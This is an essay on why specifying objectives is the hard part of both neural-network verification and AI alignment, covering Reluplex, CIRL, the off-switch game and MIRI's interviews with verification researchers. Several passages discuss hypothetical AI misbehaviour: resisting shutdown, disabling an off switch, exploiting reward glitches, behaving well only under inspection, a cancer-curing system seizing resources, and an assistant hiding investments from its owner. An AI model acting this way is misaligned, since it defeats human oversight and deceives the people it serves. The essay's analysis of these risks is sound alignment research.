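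if distance ≥ 55,947.691, own speed ≥ 1,145 and the other aircraft's speed ≤ 60, then the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500.

Each network contains 300 ReLUs, units that compute max(0, x). Each unit either passes its input on or outputs zero, so a verifier that tried every combination might have to check 2³⁰⁰ cases. Reluplex instead starts with a standard method for solving linear inequalities and lets some units temporarily have inconsistent inputs and outputs. It repairs these one at a time, and considers a unit's two cases separately only when repairs keep failing. Doing this for about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the rest. Even so, checking the property above took about four and a half days of computing. The property held for 41 networks, and the solver ran out of time on the other four.

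Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. Seven held wherever the solver finished, one timed out, and two had counterexamples. One of these two requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst advice when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested. The researchers decided that this behavior was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice, even for distant aircraft, so they dropped the requirement. In the other failure, a network's advice differed from that of the lookup table it was meant to replace, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. The solver found counterexamples in both cases, but people had to judge whether the network or the requirement was at fault.

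The table is also why good requirements were available. Engineers had spent years on it, using an optimization method that reduced collisions while keeping unnecessary alerts low. They had therefore written down an objective well before anyone verified a network, and the problem was narrow enough for experts to check the resulting advice. Katz and colleagues did not prove that aircraft following the advice would avoid each other, but they suggested combining their method with other work to show that.

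In their 2018 survey, Seshia and colleagues found surprisingly little writing on what to specify for neural networks, given how much interest there was in verifying them. They considered robustness insufficient by itself, since some misclassifications matter far more than others. They also collected other partial requirements. For a network that decides on loans, for example, a higher income should never lead to a worse decision if everything else stays the same.

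The form of the requirements has changed less since then than the networks have. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends Reluplex to convolutional networks, a type widely used for images. It still describes Reluplex's input as linear formulas combined with ReLU constraints, and cites the aircraft networks as evidence that the technique could work on real systems. Users of such a verifier must state the requirement as inequalities over the network's numerical inputs and outputs. This suits a limit on a score or a small change in a pixel, but it doesn't help them write an inequality for "the picture shows a pedestrian".

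### DeepMind's call for learned specifications

Kohli and colleagues defined a bug as programmers do, as any behavior inconsistent with the specification. They wanted to search for such bugs, train networks to avoid them, and prove their absence. One of their methods follows a range of inputs through a network. If an input x lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and a unit computes max(0, 2x − 1), the unit's output lies between 0 and 0.2. A requirement that the output stay below 0.5 therefore holds for the entire range, without anyone testing each input. Because the calculation is fast, developers can use it during training to push the network toward meeting the requirement.

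Verification presupposes a specification, and the list of future directions in Kohli and colleagues' post ends with "Learning specifications". They write that correct behavior is often hard to state precisely. They expect that as systems become more intelligent and act in less structured surroundings, people will have to build systems that use partial human specifications and learn the rest from people's evaluations of their behavior. This is close to value learning, although these researchers worked mainly on verification. They do not explain how a verifier could prove anything about a system while part of its specification is still being learned.

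## Why did alignment researchers think the objective was the hard part?

Kohli and colleagues put learned specifications at the end of a list of future work, but alignment researchers started with them. They imagined a machine that would pursue its objective far more effectively than people can, and asked how anyone could make sure the objective was right.

### The purpose put into the machine

The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised an early version of this worry in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity might bankrupt its owner by making a huge stock of unsalable bottles, which he learns about six months too late. A machine that decides when to push the button in a nuclear war would have to learn from war games, because humanity would probably not survive enough real wars to train it. If the rules for winning the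 game differ from what the country wants, the machine may sacrifice the country to win on points. Wiener concluded that people should make sure a machine's purpose is "the purpose which we really desire".

He applied this warning only to a machine that acts so fast and irrevocably that people can't efficiently interfere with it once it has started. If the factory owner checks the warehouse every Friday, the damage from a bad objective is limited to a week's worth of bottles.

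*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) and Russell's *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* both quote Wiener's warning without the part about speed. Russell had another reason, from the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, to expect that people could not interfere. A machine can't achieve its objective if somebody has switched it off, so a sufficiently capable one will take steps to stay on, whatever the objective is. Russell's example is a robot that would try to stay on because it can't fetch coffee when it is switched off, not because it fears death. This worry is broader than Wiener's because it also covers slow machines.

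### Complex values and fragile values

Alignment researchers made two claims about human values that are easy to confuse. *Complexity of value*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion site where many of these ideas developed, defines both. One is that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces something. A million zeros have low complexity because one line of code can print them, while a list of a million coin tosses almost always needs a program about as long as the list itself. An article on the AI Alignment Forum applies this idea to the philosopher William Frankena's list of good things, and claims that nobody could encode the list in one page of Python. It concedes that nobody can settle the matter without a theory of what makes things valuable.

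Fragility of value is the claim that losing even a small part of human values could ruin the result. LessWrong compares this to a phone number: dialing nine of ten digits correctly doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, argued for fragility in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, now on the site Read the Sequences. He imagined a mind with almost all human values except boredom, which would replay one highly optimized experience until the end of time. He also imagined a mind that values the feelings people enjoy but not the facts behind them, so it would feel that it had helped a friend without helping anybody.

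The complexity of human values is a reason not to write the objective by hand, and their fragility is a reason not to settle for a rough version. Neither claim implies the other, and complex values could still survive the loss of a minor part. Yudkowsky wrote that some single omissions, but not all, would destroy everything of value. The evidence is thin because he offered thought experiments and referred readers to his earlier posts for most of the argument. His examples work only if the AI pursues its values to the extreme and nobody can change them afterwards.

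### Finding diamond in a model of the world

In their 2014 research program, Soares and Fallenstein ask, "How can we formally specify beneficial goals?" This is difficult partly because "beneficial" is vague, but they also describe a problem that would remain if the goal were perfectly clear. Suppose people want a system to produce as much diamond as possible, and they define diamond by its atomic structure, as carbon atoms each bonded to four others.

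The system chooses plans using its own model of the world, which Soares and Fallenstein treat as a program that predicts what the system will observe. To score a plan, the system has to run the program and measure how much diamond the result contains. This is easy if the model keeps a table with the type and position of every atom, because a counting rule can pick out the carbon atoms and check each one's neighbors.

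Now suppose the system discovers that quantum physics predicts its observations better, and replaces the table with a mathematical object that has no rows for individual atoms. The old counting rule may find no carbon anywhere and give every plan a score of zero. Or it may pick up numbers that happen to look like the old table, and the system will then maximize those. The definition of diamond is as good as before, but nothing connects it to the new model. Soares and Fallenstein call the task of making this connection ontology identification, where an ontology is the set of things that a theory or a goal refers to, such as atoms.

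Verification engineers usually avoid this problem because people write the environment model E and the requirement Φ in the same terms. When Dreossi and colleagues required a car to stay 5 meters from an obstacle, the distance d in the formula was the one their simulator computed. When a system builds its own model of the world, nothing guarantees that the model uses the same terms as the requirement.

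Defining the goal by what the system observes doesn't help much either. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), another MIRI research program, gives the example of a system that should put food in a room. A camera and a scale check the result, and a person presses a button on seeing food. An object that has the right weight and looks like a sandwich to both the camera and the person scores as well as a sandwich. People can add more sensors, but Taylor and colleagues doubted this would keep working as systems became more capable. They wanted the goal to refer to the food itself, which again requires the system to identify food in its model of the world.

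### Why strong optimization makes an omission costly

Soares and Fallenstein imagine a superintelligent system built to cure cancer. It steals resources, fills the biosphere with robotic laboratories, and kidnaps test subjects. Its builders meant "cure cancer without doing anything bad", but "without doing anything bad" depends on culture and shared knowledge that nobody wrote down. A weak system with the same objective would not do this harm, because it could not think of these plans or carry them out.

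Taylor and colleagues concluded that making a system more capable can make it less likely to do what people want. For example, a program rewarded for points in a video game may play as intended until it becomes good enough to find a glitch that gives a huge score.

Suppose one plan in 1,000 exploits a mistake in the objective and scores higher than any plan that doesn't. A system that picks the highest-scoring of n random plans will exploit the mistake with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

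| Plans examined | Chance of exploiting the mistake |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

The objective is the same in every row. People who tested the system when it could examine only 10 plans would probably have found nothing wrong.

Some proposals would forbid the bad plans with provably enforceable rules. Russell was willing to suppose that people could enforce a rule with a proof, but he doubted that they could write one that covered everything. He compared the task to writing tax law without loopholes, "with superintelligent tax evaders".

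The argument is much weaker when a system has few options. The aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues verified could only choose among five pieces of advice, so they could not take an action their designers had not anticipated. Verification researchers mostly worked on systems with relatively few options, where an incomplete requirement does less damage.

### Four responses

If the objective is so hard to get right, a researcher could respond in several ways, which discussions of alignment often conflate.

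One option is to write the objective formally anyway. Soares and Fallenstein asked about formally specifying goals, but they considered it "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks" to write out people's full intentions for a machine. Taylor and colleagues thought writing a complete general-purpose objective by hand looked "impossibly difficult".

The usual alternative to writing the objective by hand was value learning. Soares and Fallenstein pointed out that people can build a system that learns to identify cats in pictures, even though nobody can write a rule that does it. Human values might be learnable in the same way. But the same examples can fit more than one rule. If the training data label happy people as good and suffering people as bad, the simplest rule that fits may count anything human-shaped that looks happy as good, and the system might build smiling mechanical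 dolls. Taylor and colleagues thought that the reasons for not writing the objective by hand also made a correct learning process hard to specify.

They hoped that a system could detect such ambiguities and query a person. An existing method, KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, keeps a list of rules that fit the data so far and gives an answer only when all of them agree. Otherwise it queries a person. Taylor and colleagues illustrate this with an old story about a network that seemed to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, but had only learned to detect the sunny days on which the Soviet tanks were photographed. With both "tank type" and "brightness" on its list, a KWIK system would query a person about the first American tank in bright sunlight. Under certain conditions, including that the correct rule is on the list, researchers can prove that such a system makes no critical errors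 and only a limited number of queries. The specification mining of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues depended on its list of candidates in much the same way.

Another approach is to accept that the objective will be wrong and build systems that do limited harm when it is. Taylor and colleagues, who call this error tolerance, proposed research on systems that avoid side effects, have no incentive to deceive their operators, or stop once they have done a task well enough. In the calculation above, suppose half of the honest plans are good enough and the system takes the first acceptable plan it finds. It then exploits the mistake about 0.2% of the time, no matter how many plans it could have examined.

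But error tolerance needs specifications too. Soares and Fallenstein asked how anyone could tell a system to leave the physical world alone when its own memory is a physical object. They also expected that a system with a penalty for deception would find ways to mislead people without meeting the technical definition of deception.

The remaining response is to worry first about inner misalignment, where even a correct objective isn't enough. Suppose a program learns to find the exit of a maze, and the reward formula correctly rewards it only for reaching the exit. In every training maze the exit is next to a green door, so the program learns to look for green doors. In a new maze, it goes to a green door in the wrong corner. Better value specification would not have prevented this, because the formula would already give this result a score of zero, but the program no longer uses the formula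 after training.

Soares and Fallenstein did not use the term, but they made a related point about contraception. Sex evolved because it led to reproduction, yet people who learn this don't give up contraceptives. An AI system could likewise understand its designers' goals without adopting them. Four of the six topics in their research program concerned the reliable pursuit of a given goal, so even at MIRI the objective was only one of the hard parts. A verifier would be a natural tool for those four topics, at least in principle, since the goal is already given.

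### Russell's provably beneficial machines

Russell combined value learning with error tolerance. He proposed that a machine's only purpose should be to realize human values, that it should start out uncertain what these are, and that it should learn about them from the choices people make. He claimed that researchers could already design machines that were "provably beneficial" in simple cases, under assumptions that were reasonable "if not strictly true". By "provably beneficial" he meant that a person can expect a better result with the machine than without it, whatever that person wants. His slides on MIRI's website put an asterisk on both words.

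The mathematics comes from cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offered as a formal definition of the value alignment problem. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the robot only watches the human. CIRL treats the two as players in a game. At each step, the human takes an action aᴴ, the robot takes an action aᴿ, and both receive the reward

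R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ).

Here s is the state of the world and θ represents what the human wants. Only the human knows θ, but both the human and the robot know the initial probability of each possible θ. Since they receive the same reward, the robot does better by learning θ, and the human does better by teaching the robot.

In one example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human values a paper clip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. The human makes two items while a robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. A human who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that the human prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, they are worth only 1.00, but the robot learns that the human values both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.02 in the first step and gains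 4.1 in the second. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that designers should expect people to teach this way, and that a robot will learn less if it assumes they are just doing the task as well as possible.

Asking a question can be valuable for the same reason. Suppose a robot can take a fast route through a room, which is worth 1 to the user but breaks a vase. With probability 0.1 the user minds about the vase, and breaking it then subtracts 20. The slow route is worth 0 and breaks nothing. The robot can also ask first, which subtracts 0.2, and then take the fast route only if the user doesn't mind.

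| | User doesn't mind (probability 0.9) | User minds (probability 0.1) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go fast | 1 | −19 | −1.0 |
| Go slowly | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask first | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.7 |

Asking is best here, and it remains best if the probability that the user minds is anywhere between about 1% and 80%. Below that range, asking loses more than it gains on average, and above it the robot should go slowly without asking. A formal requirement never to break the vase would also prevent the loss of 19, but the robot would then always go slowly and give up an average of 0.7.

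Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, proved a general result of this kind. A robot can carry out an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a human decide whether to switch it off. If U is the action's value to the human, and the human allows it exactly when U is at least 0, the gain from waiting over the better of the other two options is

Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] × Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × Pr(U < 0)}.

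This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly. If the slow route replaces switching off, the vase case gives min{1 × 0.9, 19 × 0.1} = 0.9. Subtracting the penalty for asking, which the original game doesn't have, leaves 0.7. A robot like this has a reason to keep its off switch working, so it avoids the problem Omohundro described.

The result depends on the human making good decisions. If the user in the vase case gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking is worth 0.7 − 2.8e on average, so the robot does better to go slowly without asking when the user is wrong more than a quarter of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. The robot also has to be uncertain by about the right amount, because it is hard to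 correct if it is overconfident and of little use if it has too little confidence. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also stresses this balance. Finally, the human has to be the robot's only source of information about U. Otherwise the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know another way, and then decide for itself.

CIRL also assumes that the human knows θ, that θ never changes, and that each player sees everything the other does. The best pair of strategies requires the two to coordinate perfectly in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called "clearly infeasible in reality". They proved that finding this pair reduces to a planning problem for a single decision maker. The number of hidden states in that problem is the number of world states times the number of possible values of θ, so 1,000 world states and 50 values of θ give 50,000 hidden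 states. This is much easier than the general problem of planning for two players with private information, but still hard. Two years later, *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) described even a game about a human and a robot preparing a meal as previously intractable.

The assumption about the starting probabilities seems the most important one for comparing the two fields. If the designer never considered that anyone might care about vases, the robot gives this a probability of zero. It then takes the fast route without asking, and the user loses 1.0 on average. The theorem still holds for the robot's model, but the model is wrong. In the terms of Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, the requirement ψ can be as simple as "maximize the human's reward, whatever it is", which sounds much closer to what people want than a minimum distance from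 obstacles. But CIRL moves much of the difficulty from ψ to the assumption φ about the environment, which now has to describe what people might want and how their behavior reveals it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues still hoped for a proof in the end. They wanted to design machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along".

### What alignment researchers thought of proof

Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI discussed proof directly in *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013). "Friendliness" was MIRI's word for what later researchers called alignment. His first example was Michael Rabin's encryption system. In 1979 Rabin proved that anybody who could break it could also factor very large numbers, which mathematicians assume is hard. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker could break it much more easily by tricking the user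 into decrypting a message of the attacker's choice, which Rabin's formal requirement had not allowed for. Another example was a new kind of digital signature that researchers published in 2007 with a security proof. The proof contained a mistake, and others broke the signature two years later.

Muehlhauser concluded that no system can be "provably friendly" in the strongest sense, because people can't be certain that the specification covers everything they care about or that the proof has no errors. Specifying friendliness seemed much harder to him than specifying safety or security, because it involves a lot of philosophy and "humans are notoriously bad at philosophy". MIRI still wanted proofs, and said "If we prove it correct, it might work", but that without a proof it definitely wouldn't. The encryption examples support the first claim, but Muehlhauser supported the second only by pointing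 to the complexity of the task and how much was at stake.

He did not expect anyone to verify an entire AI system. Perhaps only the top layer, which controls the rest, would need a design that allowed proofs. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he compared MIRI's approach to autopilot software, which engineers have to make safe from the ground up.

Yudkowsky wanted proofs because he expected AI systems to rewrite themselves. If each of 1,000 rewrites had an independent 0.1% chance of introducing a fatal error, the chance of avoiding any such error would be only 37%. In a 2005 message that Muehlhauser quotes, Yudkowsky argued that proofs avoid this problem because, if the logic is consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. Muehlhauser thought Yudkowsky had in mind proofs about the internal structure of an AI system, which would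 not guarantee how it behaved in the physical world.

Russell also admired verification. In *If We Succeed* (2022), he described it as routine for chip designs and high-stakes software, but he saw "very little chance" that people could specify their objectives completely and correctly for AI systems acting in the real world.

Soares and Fallenstein called program verification "absolutely crucial" for extremely reliable programs, but they left it to the researchers who already studied it. They expected that an AI system might need something like formal verification to check a more intelligent successor before building it. But Kurt Gödel proved that a sufficiently powerful, consistent formal system can't prove its own consistency, so an AI system that relies on such a logic can't prove that a successor using the same logic will reason soundly. MIRI had found partial solutions to this problem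 in simplified settings.

They also thought existing verification techniques could ensure that a military drone obeys certain rules of engagement. Verifying an artificial general in charge of an entire war would be "a different problem altogether", because a general has far more freedom and can invent strategies nobody expected.

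## What happened when the two sides talked or worked together?

In 2014, the year of Soares and Fallenstein's research program, their colleague Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, asked verification researchers how they would deal with more capable systems. He had interviewed at least six of them by the end of May. Later contacts included an exchange about a podcast in 2019 and a handful of joint papers.

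### MIRI's interviews with verification researchers

Muehlhauser started from a common view, which MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013) summarizes. Testing a system from the outside gives some confidence in it, but engineers can check more if they can see how it works. Unfortunately, many of the most useful AI methods are among the least transparent.

In MIRI's *Emil Vassev on Formal Verification*, Muehlhauser described two "cultures" among AI scientists. The first builds a working system and tries to make it safe near the end. The second thinks strong guarantees usually require designing for safety from the start. He placed most machine learning researchers in the first culture and Kathleen Fisher in the second. Fisher, whom MIRI (2014) interviewed that January, was running a program on high-assurance vehicles at DARPA, a US military research agency. She has headed ARIA,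 a British research agency, since February 2026, according to SXSW London's *Kathleen Fisher*.

Vassev, who worked on software for space missions, also leaned toward the second culture. Muehlhauser asked him which desirable requirements researchers could not yet formalize. Vassev thought they could formalize basically any property that somebody can measure or quantify. But he thought, as MIRI probably would have, that they could not formalize principles that depend on culture, ethics or feelings, because nobody knew how to express something like emotional bias as a state of a system.

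Muehlhauser then asked about self-driving cars. He presumed that people were very far from being able to write "never injure a pedestrian" as a formal requirement, and asked what could be used instead. Vassev suggested listing the critical situations and writing a response to each. For example, the car should slow to 20 miles per hour near a school, and turn off its engine if the brakes malfunction close to pedestrians.

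A verifier could check such rules, but the result would not cover any situation missing from the list. The rule about the engine may also be bad, since a car with failed brakes keeps rolling after the engine stops and often becomes harder to steer. Vassev acknowledged that engineers make mistakes when they write safety requirements, and he thought engineers would always need to do testing as well. His intuition was that formal methods could help build a system with "up to 99% safety guarantee". Muehlhauser had asked how much of the confidence would come from the formal methods, but Vassev didn't give a number.

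### An optimal system that nobody wanted

André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon University gave the most interesting answers about specifications. He developed KeYmaera, a tool for verifying software that controls physical motion. In MIRI's *André Platzer on Verifying Cyber-Physical Systems* (2014), he discussed ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. ACAS X belongs to the same family as the system Katz and colleagues studied, and both were produced by optimizing a written objective.

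Even for an objective that may seem as obvious as "no collisions ever", somebody has to turn it into mathematics, add secondary objectives so that the system doesn't order needless maneuvers, and model how pilots and other aircraft behave. Platzer had seen an "optimal" interim version that was "just not what anybody would want", even after many years of what he considered careful and highly skilled work.

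Alignment researchers were making the same complaint about objectives, but they mostly supported it with thought experiments. Platzer had a real case, in which experts had designed a system for a narrow problem. The flaw did no harm because people examined the design before any aircraft used it. A system that can act before anyone examines it would not have that protection.

Platzer also described a case where the formal requirement was right and people's first reaction to it was wrong. His group had designed a controller for a ground robot and proved that the robot would not collide with moving obstacles. Postdocs who tried the controller were frustrated because the robot avoided narrow doorways. Platzer was baffled too, until he realized that the proof allowed for an obstacle racing around a corner before the robot could see it.

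Suppose the robot travels at 2 meters per second and can slow by 2 meters per second every second, while an obstacle may move at up to 3 meters per second. The robot takes one second to stop, during which it covers 1 meter and the obstacle up to 3, so it needs to see at least 4 meters ahead. At 1 meter per second, it stops in half a second and needs to see only 1.75 meters ahead, so it can still pass a blind corner if it slows down. Platzer's controller did this although nobody had programmed it to. If obstacles can move at any speed, no distance is enough, and the engineer learns from the failed proof to put a limit on their speed.

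Another robot, built without verification, kept colliding with obstacles. Its designers had first assumed that all obstacles stand still. After they corrected this, it still collided, because they had not considered what could emerge from behind a wall. Platzer found that most people he spoke to in universities and industry had not thought of this either.

The story supports Smith's remark that attempts at proof reveal hidden assumptions. But Platzer said that his group might have "misformalized" the safety property they cared about, and that checking for this was a task separate from proof, which he called formal validation. One of his methods was to verify mundane properties that nobody needs for safety, to see whether a model behaves as expected.

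Platzer later had support on the alignment side from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. The institute's *AI Researcher Andre Platzer* describes a project to extend his methods to physical systems that use AI. The project aimed to reduce the effort of verification. That effort had been considerable for ACAS X, but it was worthwhile because so many aircraft would use the system.

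### Could specifications work for general AI?

Most of these conversations were about robots and vehicles, but Muehlhauser also asked about systems with much more autonomy. Gerwin Klein, who had led the seL4 proof, told MIRI that researchers did not have very good solutions yet. One partial solution was to use two controllers. A complicated one drives the vehicle, and a simple one, which engineers can verify, checks whether the vehicle stays within safe limits. If it doesn't, the simple controller takes over and, for example, flies a drone back to base.

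With this method, the specification only has to describe the safe limits and a safe response. Klein thought it would also spare engineers from predicting every obstacle, since a car can avoid something in its path without knowing whether it is an animal, debris or a child. He warned that the method would not work for everything. For the artificial general that Soares and Fallenstein imagined, it is hard to say what the equivalent of flying home would be.

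Klein also said that if people built a system with truly unexpected behavior, "by definition you cannot verify that it is safe", and they would have to deal with it more as they deal with people. His claim about verification seems too strong. A chess program can make moves that surprise its programmers, who can still prove that every move is legal. Klein's own two controllers work this way, because nobody has to predict what the complicated one will do. But people do need to predict which behaviors would be harmful, at least well enough to forbid them.

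The most confident answer came from Michael Fisher, then at the University of Liverpool. In MIRI's *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems* (2014), he described systems in which lower-level modules handle movement and planning, and a small "rational agent" chooses among the plans they produce. The agent has explicit beliefs and intentions and follows logical rules, so a verifier can examine its reasons as well as its actions. For example, one requirement might be that a robot has at least an 80% probability of replying to a question within 30 seconds. Fisher also wanted to verify that the robot believes somebody has asked a question and intends to reply.

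Muehlhauser asked whether such logical specifications would eventually have to be replaced by something more flexible, or could still work for systems that approach human-like general reasoning, several decades in the future. Fisher thought they could still work. His answer is about as close as any interviewee came to the belief that alignment researchers might have attributed to the interviewees' field. But Fisher was talking about the language used to write the agent's rules. He did not say who would decide what the rules should be or how anyone would know they were good.

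His proposal does address a problem that mattered a great deal to MIRI: a system might behave well for the wrong reasons. A verifier that can establish what the system intends can catch this, but only if the system keeps its intentions in a form the verifier can read. Fisher and his co-authors noted that the reasons behind a neural network's actions are often opaque, and the most capable AI systems of the following decade were neural networks.

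Fisher expected the verified part to stay small. When Muehlhauser asked about systems with 100,000 rules, Fisher said he hoped a good logical language would reduce the number to 1,000 or even 100. He thought the rules would stay fairly easy for people to read as their number grew, but the proofs would not scale as well.

Armando Tacchella of the University of Genoa had proved that a small neural network's outputs stay within given limits. In MIRI's *Armando Tacchella on Safety in Future AI Systems* (2014), Muehlhauser asked him about the difference between "bottom up" work, which extends existing methods step by step, and "top down" work, which begins by imagining systems several decades in the future. Tacchella admitted an engineer's bias toward bottom-up work, but thought that speculation could lay the groundwork for more tangible results. He was also quite skeptical that anyone would release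 strongly autonomous robots without convincing evidence that they were harmless.

The interviews did not persuade MIRI that ordinary methods would be enough. In August, MIRI (2014) wrote that the risks of general AI "differ qualitatively from ordinary software failure modes". Its example was a system that makes itself look safer than it is because it expects that passing a safety inspection will serve its goals better. This is a serious objection to testing, since the system could behave well only while people watch, but a weaker one to proof, which covers every run that the formal model allows. People would still have to specify which runs are bad.

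### A small verified core

On January 21, 2014, Muehlhauser discussed MIRI's strategy with Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in computer science at Stanford. MIRI (2014) published a paraphrased record of the conversation. Steinhardt thought that researchers in program analysis were already fairly good at proving that a program satisfies formal requirements, but that finding formal requirements that match what people intuitively want was much harder. He said researchers would be very happy to see progress on this problem, but few worked on it because they knew it was difficult and saw no good approaches.

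Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher with an interest in verification, and Muehlhauser, the head of an alignment organization, agreed on which step was the hard one. When Muehlhauser asked where he would direct talented people, Steinhardt first named the problem of turning intuitively desirable constraints into formal specifications. He thought the tools to start on this already existed, and that a good measure of progress would attract researchers because they tend to work on what they can evaluate.

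Muehlhauser returned to his idea that people might verify only the part of an AI system that controls the rest. This core would be relatively small, like seL4, and the rest of the system could use whatever methods worked for seeing and moving. He imagined that in a couple of decades the core might be a few orders of magnitude larger than seL4.

At the rate of the original seL4 proof, a core of 10 million lines would have taken about 23,000 person-years. Muehlhauser was counting on program synthesis, in which software writes a program to fit a specification, and on large libraries of verified code. Both would reduce the work of proving, but synthesis makes the specification even more important, because no programmer is there to notice that a requirement makes no sense.

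Muehlhauser saw that people would still have to decide what values an AI system should have when it is smarter than its builders. He hoped that by then they would know how to get strong guarantees for the core. But the parts outside the core matter too. If the vision software reports an empty road when a child is standing there, a core proven never to drive into a child that the software reports may still drive into this one. Seshia and colleagues later had the same difficulty with the sensors of self-driving cars.

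Steinhardt and Muehlhauser differed over how to reach the harder problems. Steinhardt preferred a sliding scale from current systems to those of a few decades later, although he accepted that work at the easy end might be of little use at the hard end. Muehlhauser expected that to happen often. He doubted that engineers could test a self-improving general AI, switch it off, adjust it and try again, as they can with a self-driving car. Steinhardt also did not think it was obvious that people needed to prove such systems safe.

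### "You can only verify what you can specify"

By 2019 DeepMind had researchers of both kinds. Pushmeet Kohli led the team working to make machine learning robust, and another team studied the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could in principle solve any problem. In an interview published by Wiblin and Harris (2019), *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind's plan to make AI systems robust & reliable*, Kohli called the two "sister teams" that worked very closely together.

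Robert Wiblin asked whether people could formally verify the safety of the machine learning systems they wanted to use. Kohli thought a more pertinent question was whether they could specify what they wanted, because "you can only verify what you can specify". He considered verification very hard but saw no fundamental obstacle to it, since researchers had solved other hard search and optimization problems. When Wiblin asked whether deciding what to verify was the harder part, Kohli agreed.

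Kohli explained this with a series of increasingly difficult requirements. The easiest is that a network give the right output for every example in its training data, which anyone can check by running the network on those examples. A harder one is robustness to changes in the input, on which his team was making progress. Stating the task itself is harder still, because, he said, "a task is not a data set".

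Suppose a person describes a car as a thing with four wheels that can drive itself along, and the learner then calls a child's four-wheeled scooter a car. The person explains that cars are bigger and that people sit inside them. This correction works only if the learner already has the concepts "bigger" and "inside", and Kohli did not know whether a machine would share them. Researchers can check whether a network agrees with a concept that has an equation, but he asked how anyone would verify a concept that nobody can describe analytically.

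Kohli thought AGI safety shared most of its basic problems with the safety of current systems, but he saw "a unique challenge" in the language of specifications. The designers of a narrow system can manage with a limited language, but nobody knows what language would be adequate for a machine that can attempt anything.

Kohli was still fairly optimistic, largely because of the history of software. Although no program can determine for every possible program whether it will eventually stop, verification researchers have built good tools that settle the question for many programs people use. He expected that machine learning might make similar progress, and that this might be easier in one respect because neural networks consist of simpler building blocks than ordinary software.

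### Shah's reply

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at CHAI, really liked the comparison with software and said it had shaped a lot of his thinking. One of his examples was the sorting program that returns an empty list. But he thought the comparison did not hold for long-term AI safety, where mistakes could be extremely harmful and people cannot provide a formal specification. He wrote that mistakes with traffic lights can also be very harmful, but guessed that people can specify the safety constraints for them. He considered long-term AI safety qualitatively different from earlier problems and suspected that Kohli would disagree, though he wasn't sure why.

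Shah's argument depends on two conditions at once:

| | Mistakes cost little | Mistakes cost a great deal |
|---|---|---|
| People can write the specification | Sorting a shopping list | Traffic lights |
| People can't write the specification | Labeling vacation photos | Very capable AI systems |

Traffic lights need verification, and people can verify them. Nobody can write a full specification for labeling photos, but a wrong label does little harm. The last case is the only one where people badly need a guarantee but have no specification of what it should cover.

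Kohli could have answered that this combination was not new, since a self-driving car can kill people and nobody can formally define a pedestrian. Verification researchers had worked on this problem since at least 2016 by specifying how the vehicle should behave and searching for dangerous mistakes. The systems Shah had in mind do seem different in two ways. The whole task may be impossible to specify, with no equivalent of "keep 5 meters away", and people may have no chance to recover from a failure.

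Kohli and Shah were closer than Shah's reply suggests. Shah took Kohli to mean that communicating with an AGI is a unique problem, while specifying what people want is an old one. But Kohli had introduced the communication problem as a question about the language of specifications. Both thought that people lacked an adequate specification, and Shah noted that Kohli wanted systems to learn one. They disagreed about whether this was a harder version of a familiar problem or a different kind of problem. They therefore also disagreed about how reassuring the success of software verification should be.

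Shah had a strong background in programming languages but had not done any projects combining them with AI, because he found the comparison more useful for understanding the problem than for solving it. When a reader asked whether anyone had explained in detail how a system might learn specifications from people's feedback, as Kohli's team had suggested, Shah knew of nothing beyond the basic idea.

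### Christiano's response

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, responded differently a few months later. In an interview excerpted in Bensinger (2019), *Kohli episode discussion in 80K's Christiano interview*, Wiblin summarized Kohli's views for Christiano, who had skimmed the transcript of Kohli's episode. Christiano agreed that getting AI systems to do what people want is closely linked to making them more capable, and he thought it more likely than not that people would find a good solution.

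But Christiano did not think communication was the part most likely to cause a disaster. A system that cannot understand what he wants is less useful, so companies have every reason to fix that. He worried more about a system that understands quite well what he wants but isn't trying to help him get it. An assistant might predict perfectly which investments its owner would approve of, and use the prediction to hide the ones it makes for other purposes. Better communication would not help, because the assistant already understands its owner.

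Christiano's concern differed from both Kohli's and Shah's. He thought a capable system could well contain the right description of people's wishes but might not act on it. That problem is much closer to inner misalignment than to value specification.

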